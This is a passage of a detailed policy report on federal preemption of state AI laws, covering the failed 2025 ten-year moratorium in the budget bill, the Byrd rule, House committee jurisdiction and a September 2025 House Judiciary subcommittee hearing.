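# House Judiciary Republicans and the push for a moratorium on state AI regulation

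## State AI laws, federal preemption and the House committees that deal with them

The US House Judiciary Committee handles courts, copyright, antitrust and civil liberties. Since 2025, its Republican members have joined a wider Republican effort to stop states from regulating artificial intelligence. In the best-known episode, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill in May 2025, and the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. The ban came from the Energy and Commerce Committee. The Judiciary Committee held hearings on AI before and after the dispute, and in 2026 it joined the House leadership in backing a White House plan for national AI rules.

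Jim Jordan of Ohio chairs the House Judiciary Committee. Darrell Issa of California chairs its Subcommittee on Courts, Intellectual Property, Artificial Intelligence, and the Internet, and Scott Fitzgerald of Wisconsin chairs the subcommittee responsible for antitrust. Jamie Raskin of Maryland is the full committee's ranking member, or senior Democrat.

The case for a single national rule rests largely on the cost of compliance. A company that sells the same software across the country has to check it against every state's law, which is hardest for small companies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2025), grants that displacing state rules would in principle give developers consistent rules and simpler compliance. Opponents fear that it would leave a gap in oversight. Brookings' *States are legislating AI but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025) warned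 that a ten-year halt could badly hurt consumers and small businesses at a time when federal oversight was missing.

### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. Courts have built the doctrine of preemption on that clause. When federal law preempts a state law, the state can no longer apply it. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a guide for members of Congress, describes how this happens.

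The most direct way for Congress to override state laws is express preemption, which means specifying in a statute which state laws it displaces. Lawyers then argue over what the wording covers. Congress can also add a savings clause, which protects some kinds of state law, such as the right to sue for damages.

Under field preemption, a court can conclude that Congress left the states no room to regulate a subject, even without an express preemption clause, because federal regulation is so thorough or the federal interest so dominant. The Supreme Court has reached that conclusion for nuclear safety, the registration of foreign nationals and locomotive equipment.

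Conflict preemption displaces a state law when a company cannot obey both it and a particular federal rule, or when the state law would obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected claims over car safety because of such a conflict, although the statute's own preemption clause did not expressly cover them. The claims arose under common law, the law that judges make case by case, which includes the rules on negligence and defective products. A drafter who considers only the wording of the preemption clause can therefore displace more state law than intended.

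Courts sometimes apply a presumption against preemption: they assume that Congress did not mean to override the states' ordinary powers over health, safety and welfare unless that purpose was clear. Adkins and colleagues find that the Supreme Court has applied the presumption unevenly. Since a 2016 decision, lower courts have disagreed on whether the presumption still applies when a statute has an express preemption clause.

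Express preemption matters most for AI. Congress has passed few AI rules, so courts have little basis for finding that federal law occupies the field, and state laws have little federal law to conflict with. Federal agencies can also preempt state law by regulation, but only with authority from Congress. People who want to override state AI laws therefore end up asking Congress to preempt them explicitly by statute.

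### A moratorium and a federal framework

Congress can preempt state AI laws through a moratorium or a federal framework. A moratorium bars states from making or enforcing certain laws for a fixed number of years without setting a federal rule in their place. A federal framework sets national rules and displaces some state laws on the same subjects.

If a state required employers to test their hiring software for racial bias every year, a moratorium would stop the state from enforcing that rule without putting a federal one in its place, so employers could stop testing until the moratorium expired. Under a federal framework, Congress might replace the state rule with a test every two years to a federal standard. In either case, a rejected applicant might still be able to sue under a generally applicable discrimination law, meaning one that covers every employer whether or not it uses software.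 That would depend on how Congress worded the exceptions.

People define "preemption" differently. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes it as overriding state laws with national standards, which fits a framework better than a moratorium. Zweifel-Keegan, in *Policy analysis*, a commentary for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also distinguishes a framework from a moratorium, treating the latter as a fallback for a Congress that cannot agree on policies. Maria Cantwell, the ranking Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, used the word more broadly, describing the 2025 moratorium as express preemption in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (Cantwell, 2025). Her usage fits the doctrine well enough, because a statute that forbids states to enforce their laws displaces those laws whether or not Congress replaces them.

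Supporters of a moratorium often cite the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 as a precedent. It stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access or online sales, initially for three years. Zweifel-Keegan doubts how well the comparison applies to AI. A tax on an online sale is almost by definition a tax on interstate commerce, which Congress has strong powers to regulate. A state's rules for hiring software, for example, are less closely connected to interstate commerce, and Zweifel-Keegan thought a court challenge to an AI moratorium was almost certain.

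### What the states had passed

In spring 2025 the states had many AI bills but far fewer AI laws. A figure of a thousand bills circulated in Washington. Two supporters of preemption, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, used it in the title of an article for the legal site Lawfare on 9 May 2025. Issa was still using it in September, when he spoke of "in the neighborhood of a thousand pieces of legislation," according to the transcript of the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025).

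The thousand bills are a poor measure of what companies had to obey, because most bills never become law. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counted laws instead. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reports that the group found at least 200 that the moratorium would have blocked. They ranged from bans on deepfakes, which are fake images or recordings of real people, to rules for self-driving cars. Both figures come from people with a side in the argument.

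Zweifel-Keegan named Colorado's 2024 AI act as the kind of law the moratorium seemed to target. The act focuses on "high-risk" systems, roughly those that influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans or housing. Nineteen states also had general privacy laws, most of which included some provisions that applied only to automated decisions. A moratorium could have blocked those provisions and left the rest of each law in force.

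No state had a law on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, when the House drafted its moratorium. Three states have since enacted such laws. The Paypers, a payments news site, compared the three laws in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

California's SB 53 came first. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. Those developers must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days, and the law protects whistleblowers.

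New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to bring it closer to California's law. Its thresholds are the same as California's, but developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Injured people cannot sue under it and must rely on common law and any other statutes that apply.

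Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, July 2026). The audits start in 2028.

These three laws affect a small number of very large companies. Colorado's act affects much more of the economy because it also covers businesses that only use AI systems. A member of Congress could reasonably want to override one kind of law and keep the other, and the word "preemption" alone doesn't make clear which.

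### Budget reconciliation and the Byrd rule

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, in which senators block a vote by refusing to end debate. Budget reconciliation is the main exception. Congress first adopts a budget resolution that instructs committees to change spending or revenue by set amounts. Each committee then drafts changes to the laws in its own area, which are combined into one bill. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* puts the limit on Senate debate at 20 hours, after which a simple majority can pass the bill. In 2025 Republicans controlled both chambers, so they could pass such a bill without Democratic votes.

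Reconciliation bills attract policies that have little to do with the budget. In 1985 Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia complained that one such bill contained 122 extraneous items, and the Senate adopted what is now called the Byrd Rule. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) lists six tests for extraneous matter, two of which bear directly on AI laws. A provision is extraneous if it changes neither federal spending nor federal revenue, or if its effect on them is "merely incidental" to its other purposes.

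As an exception to the first test, a provision can pass if it changes the terms and conditions on which the government spends money, and eligibility rules for a federal program usually qualify. An order to the states not to enforce their AI laws, with no funding attached, seems likely to fail both tests. A condition on a federal grant has a better chance, though a senator can still argue that the money is incidental to the policy.

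The Byrd rule takes effect only if a senator raises a point of order against a particular passage. The presiding officer rules on the objection with advice from the Senate parliamentarian. If it succeeds, the passage is removed and the rest of the bill goes forward. Keeping the passage takes 60 votes, the same number that reconciliation lets a majority avoid. Staff usually review the text with the parliamentarian beforehand, in a process they call a "Byrd bath".

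The House has no such rule. It can pass a reconciliation bill full of extraneous matter and leave the Senate to deal with it.

### Which House committee handles what

Outside reconciliation, the House refers a bill to committees according to its subject. Rule X of the *Rules of the House of Representatives* lists the subjects each standing committee handles. The lists for the three committees that matter most here do not mention AI, so an AI bill's referral depends on the other subjects it covers.

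| Committee | Subjects in Rule X | An AI question that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Energy and Commerce | Interstate commerce, consumer protection, interstate communications | What must a chatbot company disclose to customers? |
| Judiciary | Civil and criminal judicial proceedings, civil liberties, patents and copyrights, monopolies | May a developer train a model on copyrighted books? |
| Science, Space, and Technology | Scientific research, the National Science Foundation, the National Institute of Standards and Technology | How should a federal body measure a model's reliability? |

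Liability does not appear by name in the Judiciary list. The committee gets to it through judicial proceedings.

Many bills fall under the jurisdiction of several committees. The Speaker formally refers bills to committees, but in practice the House parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, decides where they go. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House*, Rule XII requires the Speaker to ensure, as far as feasible, that every committee with jurisdiction over a provision can consider it. One committee becomes the primary committee. The others also receive the whole bill, but the House expects them to act only on the provisions in their jurisdiction. Once the primary committee has reported the bill, the Speaker usually sets a deadline for the others, and they lose the bill if they miss it. The primary committee rarely faces a deadline,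 so it can hold up a bill in a way the others cannot.

In September 2025, Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican on the Judiciary Committee, introduced H.R. 5388. His office's press release, *Baumgartner Introduces Bill to Codify Trump Executive Order* (2025), describes the bill as a five-year moratorium on new state and local AI mandates that would preserve basic consumer protection laws. Plural Policy's legislative record, *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), shows that the bill went to twelve committees, with Science listed first and Judiciary and Energy and Commerce among the others.

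Addressing lawsuits is one of the surest ways for a preemption bill to reach the Judiciary Committee. A provision that bars damages claims against AI developers, preserves them, or moves them into federal court concerns civil proceedings, and one such provision can be enough for a referral. A bill that doesn't mention lawsuits may still raise the issue, because courts can read a ban on state "requirements" to include common-law duties, as Democrats on the committee argued in 2025.

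Older precedents give Judiciary another argument for jurisdiction, though not all of them favor it. A 1959 precedent assigns it bills on the states' power to tax interstate commerce, which are fairly similar to bills on the states' power to regulate AI. But a 1962 precedent assigns bills that create civil remedies for false advertising to what is now Energy and Commerce. A consumer protection bill that includes a right to sue may therefore stay with Energy and Commerce.

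A committee can also use its oversight powers to hold hearings and investigate how the laws in its area are working, even without a bill. The Judiciary Committee has done much of its work on AI in hearings. For the 2025 budget bill, however, each committee drafted its own portion. The AI moratorium was added through Energy and Commerce's portion, without the referral that would have sent a free-standing bill to the relevant committees.

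## The ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

### The Judiciary Committee's April hearing

On 2 April 2025, less than six weeks before the moratorium became public, Fitzgerald's antitrust subcommittee held a hearing on competition in AI. In the transcript, the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Fitzgerald and Jordan both argue against heavy regulation, but neither mentions state laws.

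Fitzgerald asked whether the country would respond to AI "with more freedom or with more government control". He argued that rules imposed too early protect incumbents and squeeze startups, citing European regulation and Chinese state control as examples, and he preferred to rely on existing antitrust laws. Jordan blamed the Biden administration for empowering "unelected and unaccountable bureaucrats" and wanted government out of the way. He spent most of his question time on how the Federal Trade Commission had treated Twitter, including its demand that the company identify journalists it had dealt with. He also said that facial recognition worried him.

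The witnesses brought up state regulation. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technology, counted more than 900 state AI bills since January. He asked Congress for a national approach that would leave general-purpose AI largely free and clarify companies' duties in fields such as healthcare. Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, called preemption "a whole other hearing" in her opening statement. She later told Lance Gooden of Texas that the most useful thing Congress could do was consider preempting state rules.

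Harriet Hageman of Wyoming came closest to taking up the idea. After Chilson warned her about state regulation, she asked, "So, preemption is important?" Another witness, Joseph Coniglio, said it was, and then her time ran out. No member proposed a moratorium. Fitzgerald's point about startups applies to both federal and state rules, and Republicans on another committee soon made it about state rules. But the April hearing is poor evidence that either chairman wanted to override state law.

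### Where the text came from

Hendrix (2025), in *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, traces the idea for the moratorium to Thierer, who proposed a "learning period" in May 2024 and cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a model. In early May 2025, Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, asked four technology executives whether they would support a ten-year learning period or some other form of preemption. Sam Altman of OpenAI was not sure what a learning period meant but liked the idea of one light federal approach. Cruz also wrongly described the Internet Tax Freedom Act as a ten-year moratorium.

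Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, who chairs the Energy and Commerce Committee, released the House text on Sunday, 11 May. IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress* credits Guthrie with proposing the clause and quickly winning over leaders in both chambers and the White House. According to Privacy Daily's *House Republican*, Guthrie called Jay Obernolte of California, the former chair of the House's AI task force, instrumental in the drafting. Neither man sits on the Judiciary Committee.

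### What section 43201 barred and allowed

The moratorium is the third part of section 43201 in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025). The first two parts give the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. All three permitted uses of the money concern the department's own systems.

Subsection (c) would have barred states and their "political subdivision[s]", which include cities and counties, from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems for ten years. States could still have passed AI laws, but they could not have enforced them or any AI laws already on the books. Thierer defended the idea online as a moratorium on new state laws, which was narrower than Guthrie's draft.

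The definitions made the ban broad. The bill used the U.S. Code (2024) definition of "artificial intelligence", which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals set by people. An "AI system" was any software, hardware or tool that used AI even in part. An "automated decision system" could be any process derived from statistical modeling or data analytics that produced a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". This would include a bank's credit-scoring formula, even one that did not involve AI.

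The exceptions came in a list. States could go on enforcing a law that:

- mainly removed legal obstacles to AI or made it easier to deploy;
- mainly streamlined procedures such as licensing, zoning or procurement in a way that helped people adopt AI;
- put no substantive requirement on AI, such as a rule on design, documentation or civil liability, unless the requirement came from federal law or from a generally applicable law that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way;
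- charged no fee or bond, unless it was reasonable, based on cost and the same for comparable systems.

The drafters joined these four conditions with "and", so the clause, read literally, exempted a law only if it met all of them. A general law against fraud would fail, because its main purpose is not to help AI. A court might well have rejected that reading, because it leaves the words about generally applicable laws with almost no effect. The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* treated those words as a separate and crucial exception. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group, was less confident. She told The Markup, in *Congress Moves to Cut Off States' AI Regulations* (2025), that one could reasonably read an exception as protecting state privacy laws, but that nobody could count on courts to agree when the rest of the clause was so sweeping.

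Republicans changed the wording before the House voted. AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), an unofficial copy of the later text, limits the ban to AI "entered into interstate commerce", which probably excluded very little. It also adds an exception for any provision "to the extent that" violating it carries a criminal penalty. The drafters put an "or" between the first two exceptions but kept the "and" before the rest, so reading the exceptions literally still created a problem for general laws.

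### Three state laws under the clause

The moratorium would clearly block Colorado's AI act. The act singles out high-risk AI systems, so the exception for generally applicable laws does not cover it. MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* also concluded that the moratorium would block the act.

Whether the moratorium would have blocked a deepfake law depends on how the state wrote the law. Suppose a state makes it a crime to publish an AI-generated sexual image of a real person without consent, and also lets the victim sue. Guthrie's first draft would probably have blocked both parts. The text the House passed would have allowed prosecution but probably still blocked the victim's lawsuit. If the law covered all fake images of this kind, including those made by hand in a photo editor, the state could have argued that it was generally applicable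 and that both parts survived. The state could also have argued that a law against posting an image regulates the person who posts it, not an AI system.

The third case is an ordinary statute against deceptive business practices. Its text does not mention AI, so a state could have argued that it was not a law "regulating" AI. If a court had disagreed, the state would have needed the exception for generally applicable laws and would have had to overcome the objection based on the word "and", but it would probably have succeeded. A separate regulation under the same statute that set disclosure requirements for chatbot companies would have been much more vulnerable, because it would have applied only to AI.

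The moratorium's effect on some existing state laws was unclear. IAPP's *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules* left open whether Illinois could still enforce its Biometric Information Privacy Act, which covers data such as fingerprints and face scans.

### The attorneys general and Obernolte's reply

On 16 May a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general asked Congress to reject the moratorium, arguing that it would undo states' efforts to protect people from known harms of AI. Obernolte told Privacy Daily that their consumer-protection argument was "spurious" because the drafters had specifically exempted broad laws such as those on deceptive business practices. At an Energy and Commerce hearing on 21 May, he told critics to "read the freaking bill", The Washington Times (2025) reported. He said any law that did not specifically target AI would remain enforceable.

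That fairly described what the drafters intended, though their wording did not quite guarantee it, and it answered only part of the objection. A state could have sued a company for lying about its chatbot, but it could not have enforced a law requiring the company to tell customers they were talking to a chatbot, unless the law fit another exception. Kak testified at the same hearing that traditional consumer protection law cannot deal with every harm specific to AI. Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat, was also right that the clause would stop states from enforcing laws already in effect.

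Obernolte also argued for displacing those laws because he expected that, once states had built up their own AI rules, resistance from their legislators would keep Congress from passing a federal law. State legislators "feel a creative ownership over their frameworks", he said in IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, and he blamed their resistance for Congress's failure to pass a privacy law the year before. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for business and consumers, but she thought a moratorium would give Congress even less reason to act.

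### The committee vote and House passage

The Energy and Commerce Committee began its markup, where members amend and vote on a bill, on the afternoon of 13 May and reached the AI clause that night. Obernolte told the committee that nobody wanted the moratorium to last ten years and that Congress needed "to get its act together" and write a federal framework. But the text did not require Congress to write one, and the moratorium would not end early if it did. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said he could support federal preemption but that a decade was too long, according to S&P Global (2025). Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who had signed Colorado's act, backed a pause but preferred two to four years.

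Republicans also had to explain why the clause belonged in a budget bill. Inside Global Tech's *House Republicans Push for 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025) reports that Obernolte said the moratorium would "safeguard" the $500 million for federal computer systems. The reasoning seems to have been that conflicting state laws would slow the spread of the commercial AI the government wanted to buy. The connection is weak, because a Colorado rule about hiring software would have had little effect on what the Commerce Department could install on its own computers.

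Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, but it failed 24 to 29. The committee then voted 29 to 24 to approve the communications subtitle, which contained the AI clause and radio spectrum auctions. Accounts of the markup also give a figure of 30 to 24, but the official list of actions, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025), shows that this was the later vote on the health subtitle. Axios (2025) also reported 29 to 24 for the communications section.

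The House passed the whole bill by 215 to 214 on 22 May, as Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025) reported. The House did not vote separately on the moratorium, so the vote on Pallone's amendment is the clearest record of where any House members stood on it.

### The Senate version and the 99–1 vote

A direct moratorium on state AI regulation looked unlikely to survive the Byrd rule, so Cruz made it a condition of federal funding. The version his committee released on 5 June applied to states that took money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which has $42.5 billion in grants for internet access. According to Tech Policy Press' *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025), the Senate parliamentarian decided on 21 June that the provision could stay in the bill.

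It was still unclear how much money a state would risk by enforcing its AI laws. Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium* reported that the parliamentarian later asked for wording to make clear that only $500 million in new funding was at stake, not the full $42.5 billion. The difference mattered to states counting on their existing grants. Cruz released another version, which also satisfied the Byrd rule.

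By then Republican opposition was the larger problem. Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had called the moratorium the "correct small government position". Many Republicans in the states disagreed. On 27 June, 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas asked the leaders of both chambers to remove the moratorium. The signers included the governor of Wyoming, Hageman's state. Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) notes that many Republican-run states had passed their own AI laws and wanted to keep them.

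Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley of Missouri thought the language could stop states from protecting children online or protecting people's names, images and likenesses, which matters to Tennessee's music industry. Cruz negotiated a compromise with Blackburn that would have shortened the pause to five years and exempted such laws, provided they did not burden AI too heavily, but she soon withdrew her support. The Carnegie Endowment compared the moratorium to federal privacy legislation, which had also failed over preemption.

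Blackburn then joined Cantwell in moving to strike the provision, and on 1 July the Senate struck it by 99 to 1. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to remove the provision once its defeat was clear. Still, according to Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), the provision lacked enough support even after it had satisfied the parliamentarian. The Senate passed the rest of the bill the same day, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie.

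### The Judiciary Republicans during the fight

Brief searches found no public statement about the moratorium between May and July 2025 by Jordan, Issa, Chip Roy of Texas or Andy Biggs of Arizona. One of them may have made a remark that attracted little notice, but Jordan, the Judiciary Committee's chairman, took no visible part in the dispute.

Of the Judiciary Committee's 25 Republicans, 24 voted for the budget bill in May, when it contained the moratorium, and the same 24 voted for the final version on 3 July, when it did not. These votes give little indication of their views on the moratorium, because the bill also covered taxes, Medicaid, border security and much else, and some House members hadn't noticed the AI clause. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who was not on the committee, voted for the bill in May and later wrote that she "would have voted NO" had she known about the clause,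 according to The Dispatch.

Two Judiciary Republicans, Russell Fry of South Carolina and Laurel Lee of Florida, also sat on Energy and Commerce. Since 29 of that committee's 30 Republicans voted against Pallone's amendment, at least one of the two voted to keep the moratorium. Roy sat on the Budget Committee, which combined the committees' portions of the bill. Hill Heat's *Markup of 2025 Budget Reconciliation Omnibus, Reconvened* (2025) lists him among four members who abstained there on 18 May. His public complaints about the bill that month concerned deficits and Medicaid, so the abstention is not evidence of a position on AI.

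Thomas Massie of Kentucky was the only Judiciary Republican to vote against the bill, and he did so both times. In May he cited the deficit as his reason. He turned against the AI clause on 5 June, two weeks after the House had passed it. The New American's *Ban on AI State Regulation Removed From Big Beautiful Bill* describes a post in which Massie shared pictures of the text and suggested that it would let AI companies build data centers wherever they wanted. That was probably an overstatement. A zoning rule that covered all large industrial buildings would have had a good claim to be generally applicable. A local limit on AI data centers alone would have been easier to challenge, because the clause defined AI systems to include hardware.

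## The Judiciary subcommittee's hearing on state AI laws, September 2025

On 18 September 2025, eleven weeks after the Senate's 99–1 vote, Issa's Judiciary subcommittee held a two-hour hearing on state AI laws titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" Issa opened by saying it would be "perhaps the last in a long series of AI hearings" before members marked up several bills. Bloomberg Government's *‘Californication’ of AI Renews Republican Push for Federal Rules* (2025) described Republicans as weighing a response to states such as California after the moratorium failed.

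Frazier and Thierer, who had already written together in favor of preemption, testified for the Republican side, along with David Bray of the Stimson Center, a foreign policy think tank. Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, argued against broad preemption. *AI Hearings* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, lists Bray among the supporters of preemption, but he did not ask for it in his oral testimony. He wanted Congress to update existing laws, such as those on health privacy, instead of passing sweeping new AI rules.

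### Issa's case against a patchwork

Issa aimed most of his opening statement at California, his own state. He said that the United States innovates, China duplicates and Europe regulates, and that California was now trying to rival the European Union as a regulator. He argued that companies facing conflicting state rules could not release products with any certainty, so they would give AI a lower priority and China would catch up. He wanted the "light touch" he credited for America's lead in the internet in the 1990s.

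Issa's evidence did not fully support his conclusion. According to the House Judiciary Committee transcript, he said all fifty states had put some form of AI regulation in place, then cited the thousand pieces of legislation as if companies already had to obey them. In written testimony, Thierer (2025) more carefully called them pending bills, with almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. Nobody at the hearing named two state laws that a company could not obey at the same time.

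Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, best illustrated the problem with a hypothetical in which one state requires no testing of a new model, another requires tests in 27 areas, and a third requires tests in 35. He asked how a company with a single model could cope, and Richards conceded that it would be "very challenging". But a company could usually comply by running every test that any state requires, so the difficulty is mostly the cost.

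To illustrate that cost, Frazier cited research by Engine, a group that represents startups, which found that changing a privacy policy could cost a small company about $6,000 in outside legal fees, out of roughly $55,000 a month. The figure concerns privacy rules, not AI rules, but it shows why small companies worry about repeating such work for every state. But one startup, Bria AI, sent the subcommittee a statement arguing that a moratorium would remove rules that young companies need to raise capital and win customers' trust.

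### Frazier's line between development and use

Frazier proposed that the federal government regulate how companies develop AI models and that states regulate how people use them. For example, the federal government would set the rules for training a model, while a state would decide whether schools may use it to grade essays.

Frazier (2025) based this on how companies build the most capable models. A training run can last for months, and no company can afford fifty of them, one for each state. Unlike a rule for California's schools, a California rule on training would also change the model people in Texas get, although they have no vote in California.

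He compared this with *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, a 2023 Supreme Court case about California's ban on selling pork from animals kept in certain conditions. Farmers could build new pens for the Californian market and the meat would be the same, because "a pig is a pig", but a model trained to satisfy one state would be a different product. The comparison is a reasonable argument for Congress to act, but it only weakly supports the claim that the Constitution already forbids such state laws, because California won the pork case.

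Frazier's line is also hard to apply. He objected to a California bill on AI companions for children, saying it would make chatbots put factual accuracy ahead of a child's preferences, and asked who would decide whether Santa is real. The bill seems to regulate use, since it dealt with a product for children, yet Frazier treated it as California making a decision for the whole country. A company might comply by adding a filter for Californian users or by retraining the model for everyone, so the same rule could fall on either side of his line depending on the company's choice.

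Richards, the witness most opposed to preemption, drew a similar distinction. He said states should lead particularly in regulating how people deploy AI, as in medicine, hiring and consumer protection. But he wanted states to keep more power than Frazier did, including the freedom to write laws specifically about AI, for example to stop lawyers from filing court papers with citations that a chatbot had invented.

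### What Thierer would preempt

Thierer said Congress could try another moratorium or preempt particular kinds of state law. For the second option he had a list.

State rules on frontier models and their developers were at the top of the list. Thierer argued that state officials lack the technical expertise and the access to classified intelligence needed to judge the risks. He would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation judge them instead, with more money and authority from Congress.

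The next item on the list was state laws that try to prevent algorithmic discrimination through audits or impact assessments, which are written studies of the harm a system might do. Federal civil rights law would apply instead, and states could still punish discrimination after it happened. This item could go well beyond Frazier's line. Colorado's 2024 act, as signed, called for impact assessments from businesses that used high-risk systems without developing them, including employers with hiring software.

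For everything else, Thierer wanted NIST to run a working group to help states agree on definitions, including for child safety laws. States would keep their generally applicable laws and their say over AI in policing, schools and elections. He was also open to new federal rules on transparency and to "tailored liability rules", but he didn't explain how the liability rules would affect lawsuits under state law.

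Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, agreed with Thierer that the European approach was wrong but doubted that NIST could do what he was asking. She said the Trump administration's cost-cutters had "eviscerated" the agency.

Thierer tried to show that preemption had support among Democrats by quoting three of their governors, Polis of Colorado, Ned Lamont of Connecticut and Hochul of New York. Hochul had said the week before that different rules in each state were not "a model for inspiring innovation". Three months later, with no national standard from Congress, she added to those differences by signing the RAISE Act.

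### Recklessness and the legislative vacuum

Richards called broad preemption reckless in the legal sense of disregarding a known risk. He argued that AI was certain to cause some harm, but nobody could say exactly what kind, so Congress would be taking away the states' power to respond just when people were likely to need it. He also doubted that anyone could define AI narrowly enough. Richards (2025) warned that because companies are building AI into almost every computer system, a ban on state AI regulation could become a ban on regulating anything people do with a computer.

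He also pointed to the states' record on the internet. If Congress had stopped them from regulating it in 2000, he said, websites would face no broad requirement to post privacy policies, no laws would make companies tell customers about data breaches, and employers could demand their workers' social media passwords. In his view those laws helped the industry, because people would otherwise have been afraid to give Amazon a credit card number. That claim is hard to test, but American technology companies did grow very large while states were passing such laws.

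Frazier and Richards both cited Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a "laboratory" for new policies. Richards took this as support for letting states experiment. Frazier stressed the end of the same sentence, where Brandeis said the experiment should carry no risk to the rest of the country. Frazier thought state rules on AI training failed that condition.

Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, did not see what was wrong with a patchwork, since "federalism is a patchwork". States had laws on child labor, minimum wages and pollution before Congress passed national ones, he said, and it would have made no sense to wipe out the state laws first. He was open to a national AI law that worked, but he opposed a "legislative vacuum", in which Congress removed the states' protections and put nothing in their place. He also quoted the 17 Republican governors who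 had opposed the moratorium in June.

Raskin asked whether there was any precedent for such a vacuum, and Richards could not think of one, but there are at least two. The Internet Tax Freedom Act, which Thierer had praised earlier that morning, blocked state taxes without replacing them with a federal tax. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which Thierer's written testimony quotes, bars states from enforcing laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. Both are much narrower than a ban on state AI laws, however, and the federal government continued to regulate airline safety.

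In his written testimony, Richards said "emphatically" that Congress should not preempt state AI laws at this early stage. But under questioning from Lieu, he said he opposed only broad preemption and would welcome a reasonable federal AI statute.

### How the Republicans differed

No Republican on the subcommittee spoke against preemption, but they wanted different things from it.

Issa partly conceded the point when Lofgren objected to preempting state laws while Congress had "nothing put together". He said he completely agreed that preempting "without a solution" would not be well received. A moratorium with no accompanying federal law would be preemption of that kind. He may have been predicting votes more than stating a principle, and he did not say whether he had supported the moratorium in the spring.

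Ben Cline of Virginia said that if Congress considered a temporary pause on state laws specific to AI, it had to make sure that other generally applicable state and federal laws still applied. He gave copyright as an example, but copyright is federal law, so a pause on state laws would not have affected it. His condition matters more for state laws that protect a person's name or voice. Cline also asked whether creators should be able to sue people who tamper with content credentials, the digital labels that record where a file came from. Frazier, a witness for Cline's side, said allowing such lawsuits would be a significant barrier to innovation.

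Kevin Kiley of California, a former state legislator, harshly criticized his state's government, saying it struggled with "getting water to come out of hoses". But he saw "some decent ideas" in SB 53, the frontier-model bill that California's governor signed eleven days later, citing its incident reports and its transparency about safety protocols. Frazier called the bill the "least bad" he had seen on AI development and also praised its whistleblower protections. Both men wanted such rules at the federal level.

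Kiley's reasons differed from Issa's. He thought AI might pass a threshold, such as the ability to improve itself, after which progress would be very hard to control. He said the country would get only "one shot" at handling this, so he thought state-by-state experiments were the wrong approach. He wanted a federal framework to address concrete harms and pay for research on safety and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), because companies might not have enough incentive to do that research themselves. He thought states could experiment with using AI in schools, transport and their own offices.

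Fitzgerald, who had not mentioned state laws at his own hearing in April, now asked Thierer what would happen if the United States copied Europe. He also asked Frazier which rules states could handle well and ended by expressing concern about overreach from Washington.

### Lawsuits and *Riegel v. Medtronic*

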